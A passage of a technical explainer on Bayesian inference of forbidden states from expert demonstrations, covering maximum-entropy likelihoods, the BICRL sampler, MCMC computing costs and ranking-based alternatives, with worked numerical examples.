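# Bayesian inference of constraints from demonstrations: the use of posterior uncertainty and the cost of computing it

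## What does a posterior over constraints say that a single estimate does not?

Constraint inference is the problem of working out, from recordings of an expert doing a task, which states or actions the expert treats as forbidden. It is studied in machine learning and robotics and is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner tries to recover the goal behind someone's behaviour. Constraint inference is useful because many rules of good conduct are hard to write down. A programmer can easily tell a self-driving car to keep its travel time short, but would find it much harder to list everything a careful driver refuses to do along the way. The driver's behaviour gives some evidence of what belongs on that list.

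Many methods return a point estimate, which is one inferred set of forbidden things with no measure of confidence. Bayesian methods return a posterior, which is a probability distribution over all the candidate sets, given the demonstrations. The difference matters because, as Subramanian, Liu and colleagues note in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), practitioners prefer to know how much confidence an estimated constraint deserves before they decide to use it.

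### States, rewards and costs

Researchers usually model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is one complete run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and an upper bound on their expected total.

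*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the bound to separate hard constraints from soft ones. If costs are zero or positive and the bound is zero, the constraint is hard, because the agent can never enter a state with a positive cost. A bound above zero makes it soft. For example, if entering a certain cell costs 1 and the bound is 0.1, the agent may enter the cell in one run out of ten. People also call a constraint soft when violating it only subtracts a finite penalty from the return.

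*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) includes a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and an agent earns more the faster it gets there. The expert takes the longer upper bridge because a lion occupies the lower one. The learner trains in a simulator that has no lion, where the longer route simply earns less. If the learner knows the reward, it can still infer from this apparent loss that the expert had some unknown reason to avoid the lower bridge.

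That reasoning requires the learner to know the nominal reward, which is the expert's reward without the unknown constraints. If the learner didn't know it, a low reward on the lower bridge would explain the detour just as well as a ban. Many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour, and Liu and colleagues give this as the reason the field mostly takes the reward as known. Anwar and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild in practice, because a designer can often write down the main task easily and only struggles to list the things to avoid. The assumption remains standard. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) assumes a known reward and hard constraints in its main problem and leaves the unknown reward to an appendix.

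A constraint and a reward penalty can produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a direct path earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the direct path reproduces this behaviour, and so does a ban. In a new environment where the detour earns only 8, the penalised direct path is worth 8.5, so an agent with the penalty takes it, while an agent with the ban keeps to the detour.

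Constraints learned from behaviour depend on the transition dynamics, although Liu and colleagues claim that the ban holds whatever the dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with theory and experiments, that constraint inference recovers not just the failure states but the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. A car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a tree has not crashed yet, but a careful driver's demonstrations would not include that state. Better brakes would make some such states safe, so the learned constraint does not carry over directly to a different car. In the rest of this discussion, "forbidden" means forbidden to an expert acting under the same dynamics as in the demonstrations.

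### A likelihood for demonstrations

To get from recordings to probabilities, the learner needs a formula for how likely the expert is to produce a given trajectory under a given constraint set, which is the collection of states, actions or features that one hypothesis declares forbidden. Much of this literature uses the maximum-entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced for inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. For a trajectory ξ with return R(ξ) and a constraint set C:

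P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) = the sum of exp(β R(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′ that C allows

β describes how closely the expert optimises. At β = 0 the expert picks among allowed trajectories at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimum. With β = 1, one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The normaliser Z(C) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) derives a counterpart for random outcomes, in which the expert's choice at each step depends only on what has happened so far.

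The likelihood of a constraint set C given N independent demonstrations is the product of the demonstrations' probabilities under C. It is zero if C forbids anything the expert did. Otherwise, it is proportional to 1/Z(C)^N, because the terms exp(β R(ξ)) of the demonstrated trajectories are the same under every constraint set that allows them.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) bases its method on this observation. The method looks for the constraint set under which the demonstrations are most likely. Among the sets that permit every demonstration, this is the one with the smallest normaliser, which means it rules out the largest share of what an unconstrained expert would probably have done.

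By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a constraint set, given the demonstrations, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. Scobee and Sastry apply the rule with a uniform prior, which makes the most probable set also the maximum-likelihood set, and they search for that set alone. The Bayesian methods start from the same formula but keep the other sets too. One example is the BICRL algorithm, which Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown present in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

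### Three routes and two doubtful cells

Suppose, for example, that an expert can travel from a start to a goal by route A, with return −2, route B, with return −3, or route C, with return −5. Route A passes through cell a and route C through cell c. Either or both of these cells may be forbidden, but route B is known to be allowed. That gives four possible constraint sets: none, {a}, {c} and {a, c}. Let β be 1 and the prior uniform, so each set starts with probability 0.25. The learner then observes three demonstrations, all of which take route B.

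The exponentiated returns are exp(−2) = 0.1353, exp(−3) = 0.0498 and exp(−5) = 0.0067. If nothing is forbidden, Z is their sum, 0.1919, and the expert takes route B with probability 0.0498/0.1919 = 0.259. Closing a cell removes its term from the sum.

| Constraint set | Routes left | Z | P(one run takes B) | P(three runs take B) | Posterior after 3 | Posterior after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
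| none | A, B, C | 0.1919 | 0.259 | 0.017 | 0.010 | under 0.001 |
| {a} | B, C | 0.0565 | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.397 | 0.219 |
| {c} | A, B | 0.1851 | 0.269 | 0.019 | 0.011 | under 0.001 |
| {a, c} | B | 0.0498 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.781 |

The prior is uniform, so the posterior is the column for three runs divided by its total, 1.720. Adding the posterior probabilities of the sets that contain each cell gives a probability of about 0.98 that a is forbidden and about 0.59 that c is.

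The expert has visited neither cell, yet the two numbers are far apart. An expert free to use route A would take it about seven times in ten, so three runs without it are strong evidence that something blocks it. Even with a closed and c open, the expert would choose route C in only 12% of runs and would take B three times in a row with probability 0.68, so the three runs are only weak evidence that c is closed. The basic ambiguity of constraint inference is that a place the expert never visits may be forbidden or merely unattractive, and the demonstrations can look the same either way.

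More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty slowly. If ten runs all take B, the probability that c is forbidden rises to about 0.78, and it passes 0.95 only with the 24th such run. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as more data arrive, is called epistemic uncertainty.

Maximum likelihood picks {a, c}, the hypothesis under which the observed behaviour is certain. It would pick {a, c} after the first demonstration, when the probability that c is forbidden has risen only from 0.50 to 0.53. Under a uniform prior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, is also {a, c}. A rule that picks the fewest constraints gives {a}, because closing a is enough to make B the best remaining route. The rules therefore disagree about whether c is forbidden, and none of these single estimates shows how uncertain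 the answer is.

### Why likelihood keeps adding constraints

Maximum likelihood chose the largest set on offer because adding a cell that no demonstration enters can raise the likelihood but never lower it. If a share p of the expert's trajectories under the original set would pass through such a cell, closing it multiplies the normaliser by 1 − p, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of the larger set against the smaller one by 1/(1 − p). For cell c, with a already closed, p is 0.119 and the factor is 1.135. For a remote cell that one run in a thousand would visit, a hundred demonstrations raise the probability of the larger set from 0.50 to about 0.525. The factor can be very close to 1 but is never below it, so no number of demonstrations can be evidence against a constraint that the expert never violates.

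Scobee and Sastry point out that if every combination of state-action pairs is a permitted hypothesis, the best explanation of any finite set of demonstrations always forbids every pair they do not contain. McPherson and colleagues find a similar tendency in a richer model, where the expert may accept some small probability of landing in a dangerous state. A lower risk tolerance never makes the demonstrations less likely, so their algorithm sets the tolerance as low as the demonstrations permit without leaving some neighbouring state with no legal action.

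Every practical method therefore adds a rule to limit the constraints it infers. Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints and greedily add one at a time, choosing the state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the most remaining probability. The greedy set always eliminates at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would eliminate. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the mismatch between observed and predicted behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, by less than some threshold.

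In the three-route example, the divergence is 1.35 with no constraints, 0.13 after forbidding a, and zero after also forbidding c. The algorithm therefore adds c at a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, but stops with {a} at 0.2. The number of demonstrations does not affect this result, because three runs along B give the same observed proportions, and hence the same divergence, as thirty. Scobee and Sastry wanted that property because the raw probability of a data set shrinks as the data set grows, which makes it an awkward stopping signal. But the stopping rule also discards information that a cautious user would want, since the posterior probability that c is forbidden rises from 0.59 after three runs to 0.98 after thirty.

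Other methods use a penalty in the objective to discourage extra constraints. Liu and colleagues' objective is the logarithm of the eliminated probability minus a constant α times the number of constraints. In the example, any α above about 0.05 yields {a}, and a smaller one yields {a, c}. Anwar and colleagues, who work with continuous states, train a neural network as a feasibility function that outputs a value between 0 and 1 for how far an action in a state is allowed. They add a term to the training objective that pushes these values towards 1. Users of either method have to choose the strength of the penalty, and their choice amounts to a belief about how common constraints are.

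In their own experiments, Scobee and Sastry generated 100 demonstrations from an agent that walks from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right of a 9 by 9 grid, with moves in eight directions. The algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and several forbidden cells, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right has almost no use for that move, so its absence from the demonstrations would be expected even without a ban. When they lowered the threshold, more of the inferred constraints were false. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations very well even though the rate of false constraints was high, so a good fit was little evidence that the constraints were right.

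The experiment with people is more troubling. Sixteen volunteers walked across a floor around an obstacle. Earlier walks over the empty floor had supplied the nominal reward. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three cells of open floor as forbidden. In his thesis, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Scobee reports that the inferred constraints predict the walkers' paths better than the true ones do. The false constraints shift the predicted paths towards the left of the obstacle, which fits the recorded walks better. He suspects that the model leaves out some bias in how people walk.

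A posterior would not have fixed this, because it uses the same likelihood and would presumably have put high probability on those three cells too. Posterior probabilities are conditional on the nominal reward and on β. They measure how strongly the data support each constraint if the model of the expert is right, and an error in that model can produce high confidence in a constraint that does not exist.

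The likelihood also assumes that the expert never violates a constraint. If the expert takes route C by mistake once in a hundred runs, the probability of every set that contains c drops to zero and stays there. Scobee and Sastry therefore require all demonstrations to respect the constraints, and leave relaxing this requirement to future work. Papadimitriou and colleagues claim that BICRL can learn from suboptimal demonstrations.

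### MAP, mean and quantile

A user must eventually reduce a posterior to a few numbers, and the choice of summary changes the result. The MAP estimate keeps only the most probable hypothesis, so it is a point estimate even if a Bayesian calculation produced it. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most earlier algorithms for learning rewards can be written as MAP estimation. The limits on adding constraints described above can be interpreted similarly, since a penalty of α per constraint acts as a prior under which constraints are rare.

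The posterior mean averages over hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. If entering c costs 1 when c is forbidden and 0 when it is free, the mean cost is the probability that c is forbidden. The 0.9 quantile of the cost is instead the smallest value that the true cost has at least a 0.9 probability of not exceeding, so it puts more emphasis on the high-cost cases.

With the uniform prior, the MAP estimate and the 0.9 quantile of c's cost are both 1, and the mean is 0.59. If the prior instead gives each cell an independent 10% chance of being forbidden, the posterior after the same three demonstrations is 0.70 for {a}, 0.16 for none, 0.11 for {a, c} and 0.02 for {c}. The MAP estimate is then {a}, which treats c as free. The mean cost of c is 0.13, which suggests that c is probably free. The 0.9 quantile is 1, which treats c as forbidden, because the probability that c is free is only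 0.87. Which of these three summaries of the same posterior an agent should act on depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a planning question.

In this variant, the probability that c is forbidden fell from 0.59 to 0.13 even though the demonstrations didn't change. Where data are sparse, the posterior depends mostly on the prior, so a Bayesian method is no better than other methods at determining whether a cell that nobody would visit is forbidden. It also still needs a stopping rule, and the prior serves as one. But data can overrule a prior in a way that they cannot overrule a fixed threshold. Under the 10% prior, for example, the MAP estimate changes from {a} to {a, c} at the 18th consecutive run along B.

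The posterior also depends on how competent the expert is assumed to be, and assuming a more competent expert makes the constraint less probable here. With the uniform prior and three demonstrations, raising β to 2, which describes a more exacting expert, lowers the probability that c is forbidden from 0.59 to 0.51. At β = 0.5 the probability is 0.71. A sloppy expert would sometimes take route C if it were open, so never taking it is evidence of a constraint. That evidence is weaker from a near-perfect expert, who would avoid a poor route even if nothing forbade it.

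One branch of the field, which comes from optimal control, assumes something close to the perfect expert from the start. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal (no small change to it would do better) and impossible under all others. The Bayesian update then consists of deleting the inconsistent hypotheses and rescaling what is left. Carried over to the three routes, with "optimal" meaning the best allowed route, this deletes "none" and {c} and leaves {a} and {a, c} at one half each. The probability for c is 0.5 after one demonstration and 0.5 after a thousand. The probability for a is already 1 after a single run, where the maximum-entropy model gives 0.78. Such a belief is about as modest as possible about c and takes no account of the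 chance that the expert simply made a poor choice in passing up A. (It also predates BICRL by two years, so the remark of Papadimitriou and colleagues that earlier work learned only point estimates is not quite fair.)

Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same asymmetry. Their method uses a learned dynamics model to generate alternatives that are close to a demonstration but would have earned more reward, and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour. Of the three routes, A is such an alternative and C is not, so this type of evidence is informative about a but leaves c at its prior.

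### What one hypothesis costs

The example needed four normalisers, each a sum of at most three terms. A realistic problem has far too many trajectories to list, so algorithms compute the normaliser by working backwards from the final time step. For each action that the constraint set C allows in a state, they add the reward to the expected later value and exponentiate the total. The state's value is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. The value at the start state is log Z(C), and the same pass yields the policy of a noisily optimal expert under C. Computing the optimal policy or value function under one candidate constraint set is called a forward solve. Forward solves are the natural unit for measuring computation in this field, since finding the likelihood of a new constraint set generally requires one.

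The computation needed for a forward solve varies enormously. It is small for a table of states and actions. McPherson and colleagues report computation that grows with the square of the number of states times the number of states and actions together, and a single backward pass then scores every one-step extension of the current constraint set. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates continuous systems with a table so that they can be solved with such passes, and tests this on a pendulum with a two-dimensional state. A finer table is more accurate but has more states, so it takes more computation. With neural networks, a forward solve means training a policy by reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues call this step typically very time-consuming, and they reuse trajectories from an older policy for several updates to run it less often.

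A greedy point estimate needs only a handful of forward solves. In Scobee and Sastry's grid world, the greedy method added six constraints, which took about seven solves, including the round that triggered the stop. The exact posterior over the same grid requires a separate normaliser for every possible constraint set. With 81 cells, each either forbidden or free, there are 2^81 sets, or about 2.4 × 10^24. Evaluating them all is infeasible even at a microsecond each, so any posterior for a problem of this size must be computed from a small, well-chosen fraction of them.

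## How does MCMC sample constraint sets, and what does each sample cost?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can estimate a posterior over 2^81 constraint sets from a few thousand of them. An MCMC algorithm moves at random from one set to a similar one. Its rule for moving makes the share of steps spent at each set approach that set's posterior probability. So if 59% of the steps were at sets that contain cell c, the learner estimates that the probability that c is forbidden is about 0.59.

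In the usual version, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current set C, which gives a candidate C′, and divides the posterior probability of C′ by that of C. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to C′. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it counts C again as a sample.

The acceptance rule uses only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so the sum over all constraint sets in Bayes' rule cancels. But the normaliser Z(C) in the likelihood remains, so each new candidate still needs a forward solve.

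In the three-route example, the likelihoods after three runs along route B were 0.017 with nothing forbidden, 0.683 for {a}, 0.019 for {c} and 1 for {a, c}, and the prior was uniform. When the chain is at {a, c}, the algorithm accepts a proposal to reopen c with probability 0.683 and a proposal to reopen a with probability 0.019. At {a}, it always accepts a proposal to close c. A long chain spends about 58% of its steps at {a, c}, 40% at {a} and 1% at each of the other two sets, which matches the exact posterior.

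The number of samples a learner needs depends on the required precision, not directly on the number of constraint sets. With n independent samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 samples and about 0.016 for 1,000. Smaller probabilities need more samples for the same relative precision. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 independent samples.

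### The sampler from 2007

Researchers first used this approach to infer rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat each of the expert's actions as evidence about an unknown reward function. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally. The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert's ability, much like β in the maximum-entropy model. The likelihood of the whole record is a product with one factor for each recorded state-action pair.

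Their sampler, PolicyWalk, stores a reward function as a vector with one number per state. At each step it proposes a neighbouring vector on a fine grid and checks whether the current policy is still optimal under the new rewards. The check takes fairly little computation, because the values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards. If some action now has a higher value than the policy's choice, PolicyWalk plans again, starting from the old policy. The new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of planning are enough.

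Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert. One had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimum, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The sampled rewards gave more accurate reward estimates and better policies than the single reward function returned by Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. For a problem with 16 states, they also plotted the sampled rewards of two states beside rewards that had produced the observed behaviour, and the two sets of points looked alike. The similarity is encouraging, but it was judged by eye on a very small problem.

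Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean over the MAP estimate, because a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss of value under the posterior. Later work used the same approach. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, uses the same kind of likelihood, samples reward functions by MCMC and extracts either the MAP or the mean reward.

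### BICRL step by step

Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL) applies the method to constraints. It takes the nominal reward as known and infers what the expert avoids. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar presented it in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, and the journal version followed in 2022.

In the description by Liu and colleagues, a hypothesis has two parts. One is a binary vector with an entry for every state, where 1 means forbidden. The other is a number λ that sets the penalty for entering a forbidden state. A single iteration goes as follows:

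1. The algorithm proposes a new hypothesis by flipping one entry of the vector or by changing λ a little.
2. It runs a forward solve for the new hypothesis, which gives a value for every state and action.
3. It uses these values to compute the probability of each recorded action, multiplies the probabilities together, and multiplies the result by the prior.
4. It compares this score with that of the current hypothesis and accepts or rejects the proposal by the rule above.

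The forward solve is the backward pass described earlier, with a penalty in place of a ban and an average over random outcomes. It yields "soft" values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × (1 if a leads into a forbidden state, otherwise 0) + expected V(next state)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Liu and colleagues write the penalty as λ times the logarithm of an indicator that equals 0 for a forbidden move. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so taken literally, this formula bans the move completely for every positive λ, and the size of λ can't be inferred from the data. The formulas above use a finite penalty instead, which fits Liu and colleagues' description of λ as a penalty reward and the claim that BICRL can learn from suboptimal demonstrations.

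The finite penalty matters most when the expert makes a mistake. Suppose the expert in the three-route example takes route B 99 times and route C once. With hard bans, the run along C would rule out any constraint on c. Suppose instead that entering a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 5.6, roughly the value that makes these 100 runs most probable if a and c are both forbidden. With a uniform prior, the odds are then about 1,000 to 1 that c is forbidden. The run along C counts against the constraint by a factor of exp(5.6), or about 270, but the expert would have taken route C far more often if c had been free.

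BICRL can also use incomplete recordings, because its likelihood is a product over individual steps. Each factor depends only on a state and the action taken there, since Q and V summarise everything that could happen afterwards. If half of a recording is missing, the learner can still multiply the factors it has. Papadimitriou and colleagues list partial trajectories and even disjoint state-action pairs as usable data. The trajectory formula exp(β R(ξ))/Z(C), by contrast, requires the return of a complete run.

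Some pairs are more useful than others. In the three-route example, all the evidence about a and c comes from the choice at the junction, so a recording that starts after the expert has turned onto route B provides none. A pair without a time stamp can also be ambiguous, because the values in Liu and colleagues' formulas depend on how many steps remain. Assuming that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, as Ramachandran and Amir did, removes this ambiguity.

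BICRL can process its data in several runs, using the posterior from each run as the prior for the next. This is correct Bayesian updating if each run uses new demonstrations, but reusing the same demonstrations counts them twice. Three demonstrations of route B would then count as six, and the probability that c is forbidden would rise from 0.59 to 0.68 without any new evidence.

### MAP and mean estimates from a chain

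The finished chain is a list of constraint vectors and penalties. On a fairly large grid, the chain may never reach the maximum of the posterior, so in practice the MAP estimate is the visited hypothesis with the highest posterior.

The mean of the sampled vectors gives the probability that each state is forbidden. It uses the whole chain and doesn't depend on sampling one particular set. But its entries are mostly fractions, so a user who needs a yes or no for each state still has to choose a cut-off.

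Liu and colleagues define the mean estimate as the mean of the constraint vector together with the mean of the penalty λ. Multiplying these two means can give the wrong average penalty. Suppose half the samples forbid c with a penalty of 10, and the other half leave c free and have a penalty of 2. The two means are 0.5 and 6, so their product is 3, but the average penalty for entering c is 5. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the mean reward uses the average penalty, so an agent that relies on it should multiply the two values within each sample and then average the products.

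Papadimitriou and colleagues state that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and so leads to safer policies. It should have some advantage over greedy maximum likelihood when the expert makes mistakes. Its chain can also remove a constraint it added early on, while the greedy search only adds constraints. Even so, BICRL may not have an advantage when the demonstrations are clean and plentiful.

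### What a chain costs

MCMC with planning inside the loop has a simple cost formula:

total cost = number of proposals × cost of one forward solve

Rejected proposals also take computation, because the algorithm has to plan under a candidate constraint set before it can reject it. If constraints are hard, however, a candidate that forbids a state the expert visited has zero likelihood, and the algorithm can reject it without planning. This shortcut doesn't work if violating a constraint carries only a finite penalty.

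MCMC can run quickly on a small tabular problem. On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, a forward solve that sweeps over the grid 100 times takes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 backups, where a backup is one update of the value of one action in one state. With one solve per sample, 10,000 samples take 4 × 10^8 backups. At 100 million backups a second, a plausible speed for compiled code on one processor core, the chain takes four seconds.

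Computing time grows quickly with the size of the grid. A 100 by 100 grid has 100 times as many cells, so each solve takes at least 100 times as much computation. The vector also has 100 times as many entries, so the chain needs 100 times as many proposals to try each cell equally often. The total is 4 × 10^12 backups, which would take about 11 hours at the same speed, or longer if values need extra sweeps to spread across the larger grid.

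The method becomes impractical if each forward solve requires training a neural network policy. At one hour per solve, 10,000 samples would take about 417 days, while a greedy search with seven solves would take seven hours. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), a later paper from the same line of work, lists as its method's first advantage that it infers constraints without calculating a new policy at each iteration.

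### Correlated samples and burn-in

These figures assume that 10,000 samples from a chain are as informative as 10,000 independent samples, but they rarely are. Successive sets differ by at most one entry, so they carry much of the same information. Statisticians account for this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision.

For example, suppose an attractive route runs through a narrow corridor containing cells a1 and a2, and the expert never uses it. Forbidding either cell explains the detour equally well. Suppose also that each cell has an independent 10% prior chance of being forbidden, and that there are enough demonstrations to make it practically certain that something blocks the route. The chain then has to pass through {a1, a2} to get from {a1} to {a2} by single flips. That set fits the data just as well as {a1} but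 has a ninth of its prior probability.

On a grid of 100 cells, with the proposal picking a cell at random, the switch takes about 1,900 steps on average. A chain of 10,000 steps switches only about five times, so its estimate of which cell is closed is very rough. If each cell has a 1% prior chance of being closed, the switch takes about 20,000 steps, twice the length of the chain. The result would then suggest high confidence that a particular one of the two cells is closed, even though the data cannot distinguish between them. A proposal that moves a constraint from one cell to another would fix this particular case, but whoever designs the sampler has to think of including it.

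Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect for reward inference. Their grid world has a goal worth 10 in the top right corner and an unsafe cell worth −30 on the direct path to it. They gave the samplers 50 demonstration steps. On the 3 by 3 version they drew a million samples with PolicyWalk, because its samples are so strongly correlated. They compared it with a variant that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method that follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible points. The times are in seconds per effective sample:

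| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 |

With 16 times as many states, PolicyWalk needs almost 290 times as long per effective sample. At that rate, 1,000 effective samples on the 12 by 12 grid would take nearly three days, far longer than four seconds. This comparison with BICRL is loose because PolicyWalk infers a continuous reward for every state and moves in small steps, while flipping a constraint is a large move, and because software differs in speed. Still, the measurements show that counting backups can badly underestimate the time needed to compute a usable posterior. The gains from HMC don't carry over directly to constraint sets, because a binary vector has no gradient.

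Bajgar and colleagues explain that large jumps lead to many rejections, while small jumps produce strongly correlated samples. The smallest jump between constraint sets in BICRL flips one entry. An algorithm could flip several entries at once to move faster, but most such proposals would change something that the demonstrations support, and each would require a forward solve.

The first sets in the chain reflect its arbitrary starting point more than the posterior, so users discard them as "burn-in". On the 100-cell grid, a sampler that picks cells at random needs about 520 proposals on average to try every cell at least once, so burn-in is unlikely to be shorter than a few hundred solves. Starting from the greedy maximum-likelihood set could shorten it, but would take a few extra solves.

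### Parallel chains and warm starts

Running many chains at once on separate machines shortens the wait but increases the total computing time, because every chain needs its own burn-in. If each step requires an hour-long solve and burn-in takes 500 steps, one chain that keeps 10,000 samples takes about 438 days. A hundred chains that keep 100 samples each finish in 25 days, but they use 60,000 machine-hours instead of 10,500.

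Running several chains also helps to detect when sampling has not converged. A common diagnostic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a value close to 1 suggests that the chains agree. Bajgar and colleagues reached values of at most 1.01 with their HMC samplers after 100 warm-up steps. In the corridor example, some chains would settle on a1 and others on a2, and R̂ would be high. This works only if the chains start in different places. If they all start from the same greedy solution, they may all get stuck there, and R̂ would be close to 1 even though they had not converged.

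Warm starts reduce the computation needed for each solve. Flipping one cell usually changes the values in only part of the grid, so the algorithm can start from the values of the current set instead of from zero. If ten sweeps are then enough instead of 100, the solve takes a tenth of the computation. PolicyWalk skips planning altogether when the old policy is still optimal. BICRL can't use this shortcut because its soft values assume a noisy expert, who takes every available action with some probability. Closing a cell therefore changes the values at least slightly in every state from which the expert might still reach it.

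Warm starts reduce the computation per solve, and parallel chains spread the solves over more machines, but neither reduces the number of samples needed. A chain still takes about 1,900 steps to switch the corridor.

### Hierarchical BICRL

Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose Hierarchical BICRL, which infers constraints within regions of the domain and then combines the local results into a global estimate. They describe it as accurate and computationally efficient. The method relies on BICRL's ability to use partial trajectories, because each region contains only a piece of most demonstrations.

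Dividing the 10 by 10 grid into four regions of 25 cells reduces each solve from 40,000 backups to 10,000. With 2,500 samples per region, the sampler proposes each cell as often as it did with 10,000 samples on the full grid, so the total falls from 4 × 10^8 backups to 10^8. In general, k equal regions divide the work by k, and running them in parallel divides the waiting time by k². For the 100 by 100 grid, a hundred regions reduce the total from 4 × 10^12 backups to 4 × 10^10. Shorter distances within each region should also save some sweeps, and a smaller vector should help the chain mix.

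The weakness is that constraints in different regions can be alternative explanations of the same behaviour. For example, a1 and a2 from the corridor could fall in neighbouring regions, with the junction where the expert turns away in the same region as a1. If the local calculation for that region assumes that the rest of the map is free, a1 comes out as almost certainly forbidden. The other region contains no decision that bears on a2, so a2 stays at its prior of 10%. Under the joint posterior, at least one of the two cells would be forbidden, and each would have a probability of about 0.53 of being forbidden.

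To avoid this error, the method would have to include the value of each region's exits, which depends on the constraints beyond the border. Passing these values back and forth between regions would use up some of the computation saved. Local inference is therefore safest where the regions interact little, as with separate rooms where the expert does separate tasks, and least safe where a long route crosses many regions.

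### Continuous states

Liu and colleagues list BICRL as a method for discrete states. They consider sampling constraint sets from a continuous state space computationally intractable. They also note that BICRL has mainly been tested in discrete state spaces, and they call the extension to continuous domains an open problem.

One obstacle in continuous systems is that the binary vector would need infinitely many entries. A table can approximate a continuous system, but only in a few dimensions. Dividing each of four dimensions into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells. With four actions and 100 sweeps, each solve takes 6.4 × 10^7 backups, and proposing each cell 100 times takes 16 million solves. At 100 million backups a second, the whole run would take about four months.

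A designer can instead describe the constraint with fewer parameters, such as two coordinates and a radius for an obstacle. These three numbers are easy to sample, and the description may be reasonable for a robot in a room, but it rules out constraints of any other shape. Sampling still requires the forward solve, which in a continuous space usually means training a policy by reinforcement learning.

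Such training also returns only approximate values. The acceptance rule uses the exponential of a sum over all recorded steps, so small errors add up. If the estimate of Q(s, a) − V(s) is too high by 0.05 at each of 100 recorded steps, the likelihood is too high by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. The sampler would then be more likely to accept constraint sets whose likelihood the training happened to overestimate. More accurate training reduces the error but makes each of the 10,000 solves require more computation.

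## Can planning be taken out of the sampling loop?

BICRL plans once per proposal because its likelihood compares what the expert did with everything else the expert could have done, and the learner has to plan to find out how good those alternatives were. Researchers have found two ways to avoid planning for every proposal. The learner can collect data in which a person names the alternatives, or it can sample the values that planning would compute and derive the rewards from them.

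### Rankings instead of demonstrations

Suppose a person looks at two recorded runs, ξ and ζ, and says that ξ is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gives this answer the probability

P(ξ ≻ ζ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / [exp(β R(ξ)) + exp(β R(ζ))]

This is the maximum-entropy formula for an expert with only two trajectories to choose from. The normaliser now has two terms instead of one for every allowed trajectory. Both trajectories are in the data, so the learner only has to add up the rewards and penalties along each one. It needs neither a policy nor a model of the environment.

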